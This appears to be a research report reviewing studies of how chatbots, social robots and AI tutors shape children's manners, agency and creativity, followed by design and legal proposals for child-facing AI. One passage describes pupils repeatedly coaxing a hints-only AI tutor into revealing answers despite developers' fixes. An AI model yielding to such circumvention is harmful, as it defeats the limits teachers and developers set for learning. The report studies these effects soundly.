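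The experiment's implications for manners are less clear. A parent who suddenly talks like a slow robot is imitating the machine, so a child who shouts "bungo" may be joining in a joke about it. An ordinary quarrel would not remind a child of a chatbot so directly. Saying "bungo" is also not a social norm, because nobody disapproves of a child who doesn't say it. The researchers invented the word so that no child could have learned it elsewhere, whereas children already have years of practice with people's rules about rudeness.

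The children also did not talk to another child. Joe differs from both a parent and an adult stranger because he is Hannah's equal and she knows him well. If familiarity explains the difference, children might carry habits from a chatbot over to friends before anyone else. But the children may also have held back with the researcher because she was interviewing them, in which case the result is little evidence of how they would treat strangers their own age.

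### Giving in to a robot

Knowing that something is a machine doesn't stop children from following it. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The task is easy, but the other participants are working with the experimenter and sometimes all give the same wrong answer before the real participant answers.

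The children were 43 pupils aged seven to nine at an English primary school. The researchers randomly assigned 21 to do the task alone and 22 to do it at a table with three small humanoid robots. The robots answered first and were wrong in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the children with robots made more mistakes than the children on their own, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. A child who picked one of the two wrong lines at random would have matched them half the time. When the robots were right, the children with robots did no worse than the others, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

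In a separate experiment, 60 adults behaved differently from children. Three people giving wrong answers made them less accurate, but three robots doing the same had no detectable effect.

This is fairly good evidence that a group of robots can influence what children say. It doesn't show that robots influence children as much as other children do, because Vollmer and colleagues didn't test children with human companions. An adult had also introduced the robots by name and treated them as participants, so some children may have been deferring to the adult. A chatbot that a teacher brings into a classroom could gain authority in the same way.

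But carrying a norm over to people takes more than conforming to a machine. Hannah would have to accept a norm from a chatbot, still hold it when the chatbot is gone, and act on it with Joe. The line experiment tested only whether children went along with the robots while sitting next to them, and it asked them about lines, not about how to treat anyone. The children may not have changed their private opinions, just as the four-year-olds who copied other children's wrong answers in Haun and Tomasello's study hadn't. To find out, the researchers could have asked the children to judge the same lines again by themselves, or to teach the task to a classmate who had never met the robots.

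A chatbot's influence on adults can outlast the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 adults (average age 23) to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for a milder judgement if the rating was above five and a stricter one if it was below. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after conversations with a chatbot that avoided the moral question.

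The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. However, the participants were rating the same stories again, and nobody observed how they treated other people. The study makes it more plausible that a norm could persist after the chatbot is gone, but it provides no evidence about children.

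### Knowing that it is a machine

The sceptics assume that children who know what a chatbot is will treat it differently from a person. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of under-18s and found that children who know this often still anthropomorphise the chatbot, meaning they attribute human qualities to it. A child may explain correctly that people programmed the chatbot, then ask it what its favourite colour is.

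In 20 of the studies, children treated the chatbot as a social partner, such as a friend, a teacher or a teammate. When one stopped responding, some children said that it was tired, hungry, scared or dead. Children responded similarly to characters that didn't look human, such as a tree and an emu. So although the sceptics are right about what children know, this knowledge doesn't determine how children behave.

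The same review reports that many children said "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, while some teenagers deliberately insulted or manipulated one to see how it would react. Jayathilake and Ma describe this abuse as specific to adolescence, but they found it in only one study, so younger children may do it too.

Children's courtesy or cruelty toward the chatbot is not evidence that they will treat people the same way. Most of the studies also lasted only one or a few sessions. A teenager who insults a chatbot may be getting used to cruelty, or may do it because nobody gets hurt.

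Children can also learn manners that suit only the machine. For *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* (2020), Serholt, Pareto and colleagues filmed 33 Swedish pupils, aged about eight and ten, teaching a maths game to a robot. The robot sometimes broke the unspoken rules of conversation. If it failed to pick up a child's answer, it was programmed to wait 45 seconds before moving on. Some children adapted their behaviour to the robot, while others withdrew or asked for help.

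A child who gets better at waiting for a slow robot may not have become more patient with classmates. But classmates who were watching often gave advice or stepped in, so the robot's failures gave the children a reason to help each other. A child alone at home with an AI companion wouldn't get that practice.

Carry-over might also depend on whether a rule concerns social convention or harm. A robot can jump a queue as visibly as a person can, but a child may doubt that anyone can hurt a robot. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Chinese five- and six-year-olds judge people and robots that break each kind of rule in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*.

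The children saw pictures of a vehicle heading towards one or more characters, and could press a switch to send it towards others instead. Each picture showed either only people or only robots. For 36 children, the characters had previously kept or broken conventions, for example by queuing or pushing in. For another 38, the characters had behaved morally or immorally, for example by protecting others or hurting them. After each choice, the child rated how appropriate it was on a seven-point scale of faces.

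Children's ratings of how appropriate it was to save people and robots did not differ significantly when the characters had broken conventions. When the characters had hurt others, children rated saving a person as somewhat more appropriate than saving a robot (about 2.1 versus 1.8 on average). They may have thought that even a bad person deserves some protection, but the researchers didn't ask them about pain or feelings.

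If this pattern is real, a robot could perhaps teach a child to queue almost as well as a person could, while insulting a robot would teach the child little about hurting people. But the evidence is weak. Children also gave slightly higher ratings to saving people who had broken conventions than to saving robots that had done so (about 2.4 versus 2.2), and a direct comparison of the two groups of children found no significant difference. The children were also judging who should survive a crash, which is very different from deciding whose behaviour to copy.

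### Mediators and practice partners

A machine can also be designed to improve how two children treat each other while they are together. Each child is already dealing with a person, so the remaining question is whether any improvement lasts once the machine is gone.

Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018), in *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, tested this with 64 children aged three to six, who played in pairs for 50 minutes with a small robot called Keepon. In one of two randomly assigned conditions, the robot pointed out when the pair began to fight over a toy and suggested how they might settle it. In the other, it ran the same activities but did not intervene in their conflicts. Children were more likely to resolve conflicts constructively when the robot intervened.

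The robot's suggestions followed the steps of a school negotiation programme. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) gives an example: "Telling each other what you want/how you feel can help." It also reports that a person operated the robot. The experiment therefore shows what someone can achieve by speaking through a robot, while an AI mediator would have to notice the quarrel and time its advice by itself.

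Shen and colleagues assigned children at random, so their study is the strongest evidence that a machine's prompts can improve how children handle a real quarrel. It supports coaching. The results may differ from Killen and Turiel's finding that children negotiated less when a teacher was present because the robot left the solution to the children, whereas teachers who step in usually take over. The robot may also have helped mainly by interrupting, since Shen and colleagues found that successfully pointing out the start of a conflict was a key part of its role. If so, the children may have benefited from the pause without learning how to negotiate.

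The experiment couldn't tell these apart because the robot was there throughout. The earlier research on siblings was better in this respect because the researchers later filmed the children with no parent taking part. The robot may also suit some children better than others. Labroots (2018) quotes the researchers' warning that a different approach might work better for children from poorer homes, who tend to get less formal teaching in social skills.

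Lilo has the opposite limitation, because the child practises only on two AI characters, Sagi and Reut, and never has a real quarrel. Elbaum and colleagues found that the 28 children became more confident about coping with unpleasant messages sent to them. Their confidence in responding when another child was the target also rose, from 4.58 to 5.38 out of 7. They didn't find it significantly easier to recognise unpleasant messages.

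The study had no control group, and an experimenter read the confidence questions aloud, which makes children more likely to give answers they think will please the experimenter. One girl said she had been unable to make peace between her friends when they fought that day, but thought she had learned how to do it better after using Lilo. Nobody observed whether she did better the next time.

The Lilo study may also have measured the wrong outcome, because it measured confidence but not skill. Elbaum and colleagues cite a randomised trial of similar training for adults, in which gains in skill carried over to new situations but gains in confidence did not. If the same is true of children, the study left out the outcome more likely to carry over.

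Practice is also less likely to help if the characters react differently from classmates, and the children disagreed about how realistic Sagi and Reut were. One girl used the word "empathetic" and noticed that neither character remarked on it, although real children would have told her it sounded grown-up. Another child found the characters too stubborn, because he could usually persuade his real friends. A child could get good at Lilo by learning that Sagi softens after a few constructive messages, but Joe might stay angry after ten, or forgive Hannah before she has written one.

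### The missing experiment

*Empathetic robots*, an article by the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, describes an experiment that measured how children treated someone else after meeting a robot. Of four groups of children, one spent time with a robot that responded to them, and another met no robot. Each child then divided ten stickers between themselves and an imagined child. Those who had met the responsive robot tended to share more than the other groups.

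This is encouraging but weak evidence that kindness can carry over to people. The article gives no figures for the difference, and the children shared with an imagined person soon after meeting the robot. The responsive robot may simply have put them in a good mood.

A better experiment would randomly assign children aged eight to ten to use one of three apps for eight weeks. The first would be a companion that usually takes the child's side. The second would be the same companion, instructed to sympathise but also to ask what the other child might say. The third would be a drawing app with no chat. For safety, the agreeable companion should be no more flattering than products children already use, and an adult should check the conversations for signs of serious trouble.

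A study could realistically last eight weeks. Kory Westlund's *Kids' relationships and learning with social robots* describes one in which 49 children each played storytelling and conversation games with a robot in eight weekly sessions. Recruiting enough children would be harder. If the effect were about as small as in the three-week study of adults with agreeable chatbots (roughly 0.2 standard deviations), researchers would need about 400 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. They should also recruit only one child from each class, so that classmates with different apps couldn't influence each other.

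Before and after the eight weeks, each child would play with a friend and, separately, with an unfamiliar child of the same age. Neither partner would have used any of the apps. The pair might have to build a bridge with too few blocks, which would give them something to disagree about. The researchers would film them with no AI or adult in the room. People who didn't know which app the child had used would watch the films and count insults, complaints that gave a reason, offers of compromise and attempts to make up. The researchers would film the children again three months later.

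| Difference between children who used the two companions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| None with either partner | Children kept the lesson to the machine, or learned nothing from it |
| With the friend only | Carry-over is selective, as it was with "bungo" |
| With both partners | The companion changed how children treat other children more generally |
| After eight weeks but not three months later | The change depended on recent use |

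The children with the drawing app would help show which companion had made the difference. If they behaved like the children with the agreeable companion, its agreement probably did no harm and the other companion's questions about the other child's side helped. If they behaved like the children who were asked those questions, the agreeable companion was probably harmful.

Finding no difference would be the hardest result to interpret. To make it clearer, the researchers could also have every child talk to a new, neutral chatbot about a quarrel, much as the "bungo" experiment used a second character. If the two companions led children to handle this conversation differently but did not change how they played with other children, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics' view that children can learn a way of behaving from a machine and use it only with machines.

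## Effects on agency and creativity

An AI system can take a decision away from a child by stopping her from doing something or by doing it for her. A filter that blocks Hannah's message to Joe constrains her. A chatbot that writes the message for her leaves her just as little to decide, even though it does not constrain her. Researchers have studied constraint mostly in how adults organise children's time, and help that comes too easily mostly in schoolwork.

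### Choosing a goal without a reminder

Executive functions are the mental skills people use to control their thoughts and actions in pursuit of a goal. A child who puts on a coat when a parent reminds him is using these skills to pursue a goal the parent chose. If he thinks of the coat himself before going out into the snow, he has to choose the goal and keep to it. Psychologists call this ability self-directed executive function, and it is a large part of agency.

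*Less-structured time in children's daily lives predicts self-directed executive functioning* (Barker, Semenov and colleagues, 2014) tested whether six-year-olds who spent more time in activities that adults did not run had better self-directed executive functioning. The parents of 70 children described their child's past week in half-hour slots. The researchers counted lessons, organised sport, homework and chores as structured, and play, reading, outings and screen time as less structured. Children spent an average of 6 hours that week on structured activities and 32 on less-structured ones.

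Each child then had a minute to name as many animals as possible, and another minute for foods. The score depended on how often the child switched from one group of related words to another. A young child may list five breakfast foods and stop. To go on, the child has to notice when to switch and think of a new group, such as vegetables, without a hint from the experimenter.

Children who spent more time in less-structured activities scored higher, after adjustments for age, gender, vocabulary and family income. Less-structured time accounted for about 7% of the remaining variation in scores. Children with more structured time tended to score lower, though this result just missed statistical significance. Neither kind of time predicted scores on two computer tests in which the experimenter set the rules.

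This is weak evidence that free time builds agency. The main analysis covered only about 50 children, mostly from well-off suburbs, and there was no link in the oldest quarter of the sample. Museum visits, family outings and parties predicted the score, but playing alone and reading did not. That fits the theory poorly, because adults usually decide when a family goes to a museum.

The study also can't establish cause. Parents may give a child more free time because she already uses it well, or the parents' own abilities may influence both how much free time she gets and how well she uses it. Barker and colleagues suggest testing for cause by randomly assigning children to summer camps with more or less structure. Their categories are also hard to apply to AI, because all screen time counted as less structured. An hour with a chatbot would count as less structured even if the chatbot chose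 every topic.

### A chat with virtual classmates

In *Peers4U*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded who took the lead when 22 Chinese children aged six to eight learned subtraction with AI. Each child first solved a problem alone on a tablet by drawing, writing or moving virtual objects, then joined a group chat with four virtual classmates who had their own solutions to show. In half the groups, two classmates made mistakes and asked for help.

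Most children replied to messages more often than they started exchanges, and those who rarely replied hardly ever started one either. The number of messages per child ranged from 0 to 79. In the group chat, children answered 69% of the questions the software addressed to them, 29% of those it put to the whole group, and none of the 19 that one virtual classmate asked another.

If a child ignored a topic, the software could try twice more. These follow-ups raised the share of group topics with a reply from 29% to 69%, partly by asking questions that left children less to say. Closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, appeared in 11% of opening messages and 79% of last follow-ups.

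These figures don't mean that AI made the children passive. The software brought up a topic whenever a child had been idle for a while, so the children had plenty to reply to, and Zheng and colleagues did not compare them with children chatting with real classmates. Some children also took the initiative. Eleven chose to return to the drawing area and made 29 more solutions in total, and one noticed his own mistake while explaining the problem to a virtual classmate. Another child became angry when a classmate who had used her method praised a different one. She stopped replying, and rejoined the chat only after telling the group why she was upset.

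Of the 20 children who took a final test, 11 showed some improvement, such as a new strategy or a clearer drawing. The study didn't test whether they would have improved as much by working alone for 40 minutes.

### Tutors that give answers and tutors that give hints

AI can most easily do a child's thinking when it helps with homework. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem with an experiment that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, involved nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice, and a control group with only ordinary resources such as textbooks.

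*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the plain chatbot improved students' results in practice by 48% and the tutor with hints improved them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than the control group. Students who had received hints did about as well as the control group, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The hints therefore prevented most of the harm, but the improvement in practice led to no measurable benefit without the AI.

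The tutor with hints was the more constraining of the two because it didn't give students the answers they wanted. In this case the constraint protected their agency, since they still had to find the answers themselves. Gray argues against adult interference without distinguishing this kind of limit from one that stops a child from trying at all.

Later research partly supports the result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identified six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations (0.18 in the Turkish experiment). In one of the four, secondary pupils had to take notes while they used AI to understand a text. The other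 two experiments found no such gain. In one, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in guidance than from ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

The harm from plain chatbots now looks less general than it did in 2024. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments and found that learners who had used AI did slightly better on tests taken without it, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. In their own experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use any AI tool scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards. They were still 0.21 ahead a week later, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

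Most students in that experiment used the full 35 minutes, and AI made no significant difference to how long they studied. At home, a pupil can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as pupils without AI scored as well as they did. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which used millions of records from a commercial maths platform, similarly concludes that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them.

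Students can do better on homework with AI without learning more. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave about half of 153 students in a course on mathematical proof earlier access to AI support. Their homework scores rose by about 2.6 points after adjustment for earlier homework. In the next exam, which students took without AI, they averaged 70.0, compared with 71.5 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

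These older students may not be a good guide to children of Joe and Hannah's age. The November 2026 version of *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies of maths learning with 6,061 participants. The average effect of AI on maths performance was 0.52 standard deviations overall and 0.83 in primary schools. The effect was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and 0.09 when AI replaced the teacher, though only four studies tested replacement.

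One of their comparisons seems to count against the view that hints make AI tools more effective. Tools modified to improve the maths or the teaching had an effect of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for unmodified tools. But the modifications included many changes besides withholding answers, and the studies also differed in other ways. Seventeen of the 37 studies did not assign learners at random, and only three tested learners again after a delay. Trials that varied the guidance but kept the tool the same are better evidence on hints, and most of those favour hints.

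*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which human tutors checked each message that an AI drafted for pupils on a maths platform. The tutors approved the vast majority without changes. These pupils corrected their misconceptions as well as pupils who had only human tutors, and they did better on the topics that followed. The trial doesn't show how pupils would do with an unsupervised AI tutor.

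### Giving up sooner

How long someone keeps trying is a more direct measure of agency than test scores, which measure knowledge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), paid participants worked on fraction problems. One group could ask ChatGPT for hints, answers or full solutions, although it wasn't available for every problem. The other group had a panel of tips. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which summarises this experiment and two related ones, AI improved people's performance while they had it, but afterwards they persisted less and did worse on their own.

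How people used the AI also seemed to matter. According to Contractor and Reyes, participants who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers. Participants chose for themselves which to ask for, so those who chose hints may have been keener to learn from the start.

*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a platform where some pupils coaxed an AI tutor meant to offer only hints into giving away answers. Each time the developers made this harder, pupils quickly found new ways to do it, which undid some of the improvement. Like some Roblox players who get around a filter, these pupils showed initiative, though not the kind their teachers wanted. The platform's results improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, when teachers no longer required pupils to use it. The developers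 think this is because the pupils who carried on were more motivated.

All of these studies concern schoolwork. If their findings also apply to social skills, Hannah will learn more from a coach that asks what she wants Joe to do than from one that writes a tactful message for her. She may also learn how to get the coach that asks questions to write the message for her.

### What creativity scores leave out

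Counting the ideas a child produces with AI, or having judges rate the finished work, does not show whether the child can still produce good ideas without it. These measures also do not show whether children who use the same AI end up with similar ideas.

The essays from Contractor and Reyes's experiment illustrate why unaided work matters. Graders rated accuracy, evidence and style rather than creativity, but the same problem arises with a story. The table compares, in standard deviations, AI users' essays with those of students who had no AI.

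| How the student used ChatGPT | Share of AI users | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help with the work | 61% | 0.09 better | 0.23 better |
| Both ways | 27% | 0.89 better | 0.25 better |
| To do the work | 9% | 1.50 better | 0.14 worse |

The students who let ChatGPT do the work had by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. There were only about six of them, and they chose to work that way, so the table illustrates the pattern but does not prove that delegating caused them to lose the advantage.

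To measure how alike texts are, researchers use software that turns each text into a long list of numbers representing its content. They then compare every pair of lists, *a* and *b*:

*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)*

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Two texts with the same pattern of numbers score 1, and texts with less in common score lower. The measure detects shared subject matter well, but it can miss a small twist that makes one story much more inventive than another.

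### Stories, drawings and robots

There is little evidence on how constraint affects creativity. The studies of risky play assessed it through interviews and observation. Barker and colleagues mention a comparison in which 12-year-olds at Montessori schools, where pupils choose much of their own work, completed a story more creatively than other pupils. The Montessori pupils also wrote more sophisticated sentences, so the difference in creativity may partly reflect their writing skills.

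Research with robots has had more hopeful results. *Social Robots as Creativity Eliciting Agents* (Ali, Devasia and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments in which 169 children aged five to ten played with a small social robot called Jibo. In a game where the child and the robot drew together, children whose robot drew creatively produced more creative drawings than children whose robot did not. A game about inventing titles for ambiguous pictures had a similar result. In a building task, children had more ideas, and more original ones, when the robot asked them questions and set them challenges.

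Because the researchers assigned children at random, this is good evidence that a robot can make children more creative during play, but it doesn't establish that the effect lasts for weeks. The robot set an example or asked questions and left the child to make something, so the experiments provide little evidence about software that produces a finished picture on request.

Researchers have tested that kind of help mostly on adults. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with ideas from AI. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another. If the same happened in a class of ten-year-olds, a teacher reading any one story might see an improvement, even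 though the class as a whole had fewer different ideas.

This loss of variety doesn't always occur. The undergraduates' essays were no more alike with AI than without it, as average similarity changed by only 0.003 from 0.788. Contractor and Reyes suggest that this is because essay questions have many good answers, but that is doubtful, since short stories can vary even more. Their students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, and people who ask for explanations may keep more of their own ideas than people who ask for a plot.

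### Pretend play with a toy that answers

Pretend play takes both creativity and self-direction. In an example from Barker and colleagues, a child who uses a wooden spoon as a wand has to keep that idea in mind and resist stirring with the spoon. A child playing with an ordinary doll has to invent everything the doll says. An AI toy does that part for her, so she has less to invent, though the toy may also give her something unexpected to respond to.

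Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, let 76 American children aged seven to nine design an AI version of a familiar toy. Each child uploaded a picture of the toy to a school computer, gave it a job, a personality and rules, and then chatted with it. One child's shark worked at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the child asked for a burger, the shark told a joke about one, whereas a playmate would probably have handed over an imaginary burger. The shark did better when the child then asked where the restaurant's owner was, replying that he was in his office counting his treasure.

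The toy's replies could also give children new ideas. When a toy polar bear proposed a flying game, the child told it to fly. Xiao and colleagues cite other research that found younger children had trouble fitting AI toys into pretend play, and that the toys handled turn-taking and emotions badly. None of this establishes whether children pretend more or less inventively with an AI toy than with a silent one.

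### What children change when they design the toy

Of the 71 children whose designs the researchers could analyse, 41% gave their toy a job helping or looking after people, and 11% gave it fantastic powers such as freezing time. About two-thirds wanted it to be warm or cheerful, and few mentioned intelligence. More than half wrote a rule about manners, such as not bullying anyone or saying bad words, and 38% wrote that the toy must not hurt people.

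This differs from the rule-making that Piaget considered important, because the children made rules for a toy and did not have to agree on them with an equal. They were also in a classroom, where teachers had given them lists of words to choose from, so some may have just written down what teachers tell them.

Many children kept designing the toy while they talked to it. Of the 68 whose chats the researchers analysed, 27 told the toy new facts about itself, such as its name or who its sister was. Some of them later checked whether it remembered. Nineteen tried to mislead it with a false statement, for example about what the caterpillar in a storybook had eaten.

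The researchers identified 58 episodes in which the toy did not behave as the child expected, often because it did not keep to its assigned role. In 48, the child corrected the toy, reminded it or explained again. The child changed the toy's settings in only three. In one of these, the child had made the toy a fisherman and asked whether it was one. It said no, so the child rewrote its purpose, asked again, and rewrote it once more when the answer was still wrong.

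Most companies that sell AI toys decide the character in advance, so these children had unusual control over theirs. The software ran on a small language model, far weaker than the best current ones. A toy with a stronger model would presumably stay in character more reliably, which would make it more enjoyable and give children fewer reasons to correct it. But this toy's lapses may have given them more practice at deciding what they wanted and insisting on it.

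## Design choices and legal rules for child-facing AI

Companies that make games and chatbots for children have to choose what to block, and when, before experiments have settled the question. The research so far supports six design choices, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Saha and colleagues reviewed studies of young people and AI and found 52 safeguards, of which 24 were only proposals and 13 had been evaluated. None of the studies tested a safeguard after young people had time to find ways around it.

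### Blocking hazards and questioning rudeness

A system should block a message if it contains a hazard that a child can't judge, such as grooming, sexual content or encouragement to self-harm, because the harm could be serious. But software misses some hazards and flags some harmless messages. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which even the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges between young people and generative AI. Other systems flagged ordinary talk between friends, or classified teenage exaggeration as a real crisis.

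Messages about self-harm need separate rules because a child who sends one may be asking for help. If a filter hides "I want to hurt myself" from a friend, the friend can't tell an adult. The system should block messages that encourage self-harm, but if a child talks about hurting herself, it should put her in touch with a person.

For a mild insult between children who know each other, a visible prompt with a reason is better than a silent rewrite. If Hannah types an insult to Joe, the prompt might read, "This could hurt Joe. Do you want to tell him what he did wrong instead?" The best evidence is Twitter's experiment, which is fairly strong for adults but didn't study ten-year-olds. The drawback is that Joe will probably still receive most of the insults. If he has asked Hannah to stop, or several classmates are insulting him at once, the game should block the message.

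A company that prefers rewriting could show Hannah the new wording before Joe sees it, and let her accept it, change it or write her own. Saha and colleagues report that children preferred AI that offered suggestions and left the important choices to them. Those children were mostly making stories and other creative work, so they might feel differently in a quarrel.

### Loosening control and leaving room for repair

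Constraints should loosen as a child gets older and builds a record of good behaviour. A child can't practise holding back insults while software makes them impossible. The evidence for loosening constraints is indirect and comes from studies of mothers and mentors whose help ended. No published trial appears to have tested loosening a chat filter in stages.

To judge a child's record, a game could use complaints that a moderator has upheld:

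*complaint rate = upheld complaints ÷ messages sent*

The complaint rate is a better measure than the number of filtered messages, which Hannah could lower by misspelling her insults. But the rate is unreliable for a child who rarely chats. One complaint in 50 messages and 20 complaints in 1,000 both give a rate of 2%, but the single complaint could easily be a one-off. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since the company has to keep a record of each child's behaviour. It should delete old complaints so that a bad month at age nine doesn't count against Hannah at eleven.

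Children should also get a chance to protest and make up before the system steps in, although the evidence is mixed. Preschool children negotiated less when a teacher was present, and Saha and colleagues describe a study in which rapid AI prompts interrupted children's discussions. But children settled conflicts more constructively when the robot Keepon stepped in as a quarrel began.

As a reasonable compromise, the software can wait while both children are still answering each other and neither is making threats. If one goes quiet or the other repeats an insult, it can ask whether they want help. A stronger child may still win by wearing the other down while the software waits, so each child needs a button that brings help immediately.

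### Disagreement and appeals

A companion chatbot should disagree with a child who has treated someone badly, and encourage her to talk to that person. The evidence comes from experiments with adults, who were more willing to apologise after criticism than after agreement. Specialists in child development tend to support the idea. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) summarises consultations in which they described "real and sometimes raw feedback" as part of how teenagers learn social norms.

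Neugnot-Cerioli explains this through prediction error. For example, a teenager expects her friend to laugh at a joke, but the friend is offended, and the mismatch makes her reconsider. An AI companion that laughs at every joke never produces this mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from research on how teenagers learn from feedback in general. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's objection works as well as a friend's.

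A chatbot designed to agree less with children may misjudge a quarrel, and the child may switch to a more agreeable app. Designs that encourage children to spend time with people instead are largely untested. Saha and colleagues found proposals for natural stopping points and reminders to contact friends, but no evaluation long enough to show whether these reduce dependence on an AI companion.

Finally, children should be able to contest a decision. In a study by Saha and colleagues, experts and guardians discussing virtual-reality games warned that mistaken or unexplained moderation could make children feel humiliated. No study in this report tested whether being able to appeal helps a child accept a rule, so the main reason to allow appeals is fairness.

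If the filter blocks a word that one child meant as a joke, the game could ask the other child whether they mind it. That child might feel pressured to say no, so the answer should stay private. A person should review any long suspension, though this takes staff time. Some children will also abuse the process. Guardians have told researchers they worry that children will learn to provoke the moderator into acting against someone else.

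### The same insult at seven, eleven and fifteen

Suppose Hannah types "you're a stupid cheat" to Joe, a school friend her age. No study in this area compares how children of seven, eleven and fifteen respond to a block, a prompt or an unfiltered insult, so the settings below are a judgement, based partly on research with younger children and adults.

| Hannah's age | What happens to the message | What Hannah gets | When someone else steps in |
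|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The game holds it back | A short reason, read aloud, and help saying what Joe did | An adult helps if the quarrel continues |
| 11 | She sees a prompt and can still send it | A reason, then Joe's reaction if she sends it | Either child asks for help, or she keeps insulting him |
| 15 | It goes straight to Joe | Joe's reaction | Joe complains, or several people target him |

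At seven, Hannah is only beginning to agree on common rules with her playmates and may struggle to read a long notice. She presumably has most of her quarrels face to face, so blocking this one takes little practice away from her.

By age eleven, a child can probably imagine how an insult will make a friend feel, but she may forget to do so when she is angry. A prompt before she sends the message gives her a moment to think. If she sends it anyway, she finds out how it affects her friend.

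Fifteen-year-old friends may insult each other for fun. Twitter's prompts to reconsider offensive replies lost some of their effect over time, so prompting these friends before every insult would probably teach them to click without reading. The prompt should stay on for messages to strangers, who can't tell that the sender is joking.

Threats stay blocked at every age. Age is only a rough guide to which children need prompts. An impulsive fifteen-year-old may need them more than a careful eleven-year-old, which is the reason for considering a child's record as well.

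### What parents, experts and young people want

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Chen and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18, who read invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, the child asked for "a really mean roast" to use on someone at school, and the chatbot discouraged cruelty but offered a gentle joke instead. One parent wanted the chatbot to refuse and say that being mean to friends isn't good. Another mainly wanted to know why the child wanted to be mean.

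Across all the exchanges, 14 parents wanted the chatbot to explain what was wrong with a request, and 14 wanted it to find out what the child meant. Only six specifically asked it to refuse and give a reason. Most of these parents therefore wanted something closer to coaching than to blocking. Parents of teenagers tended to agree on wanting explanations, while parents of younger children wanted a wider range of responses. Many also wanted simpler language, and one thought "asphyxiation" was too big a word for a warning about a stove.

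*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Mohi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 parents and developmental psychology experts, who read real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents tended to judge a conversation by a single worrying remark, while experts looked for patterns, such as repeated mentions of self-harm.

The two groups also disagreed about when to alert parents. Many parents wanted alerts about sensitive topics such as drugs and bullying. Experts wanted to limit alerts to crises, because teenagers who feel watched may stop confiding in the companion. The experts added that some parents would overreact, which is a good reason for a companion to suggest "an adult you trust" instead of always naming a parent.

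Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues preferred soft stops to flat refusals. In a soft stop, the character finds a reason within the story to change direction. Soft stops may keep a teenager from looking for an app with weaker safeguards, but they don't fit well with what the parents interviewed by Driscoll and colleagues wanted, because a teenager who doesn't notice the limit won't learn the reason for it.

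Saha and colleagues report that young people wanted opportunities to challenge automated decisions, and that children thought chatbots were the wrong place to take a life-threatening problem. But young people who helped design AI for schools sometimes proposed surveillance and punishment themselves.

The interviews are useful for finding out what families would accept and for choosing what to test, but these preferences aren't evidence that a design works. Parents may want alerts that make their children more secretive, and children may want a companion that makes it harder for them to apologise. With 24 or 26 participants, the interviews also can't show how common each view is.

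### What the law limits

Lawmakers have focused more on companion chatbots than on filters that change what one child says to another. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve US states had passed by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

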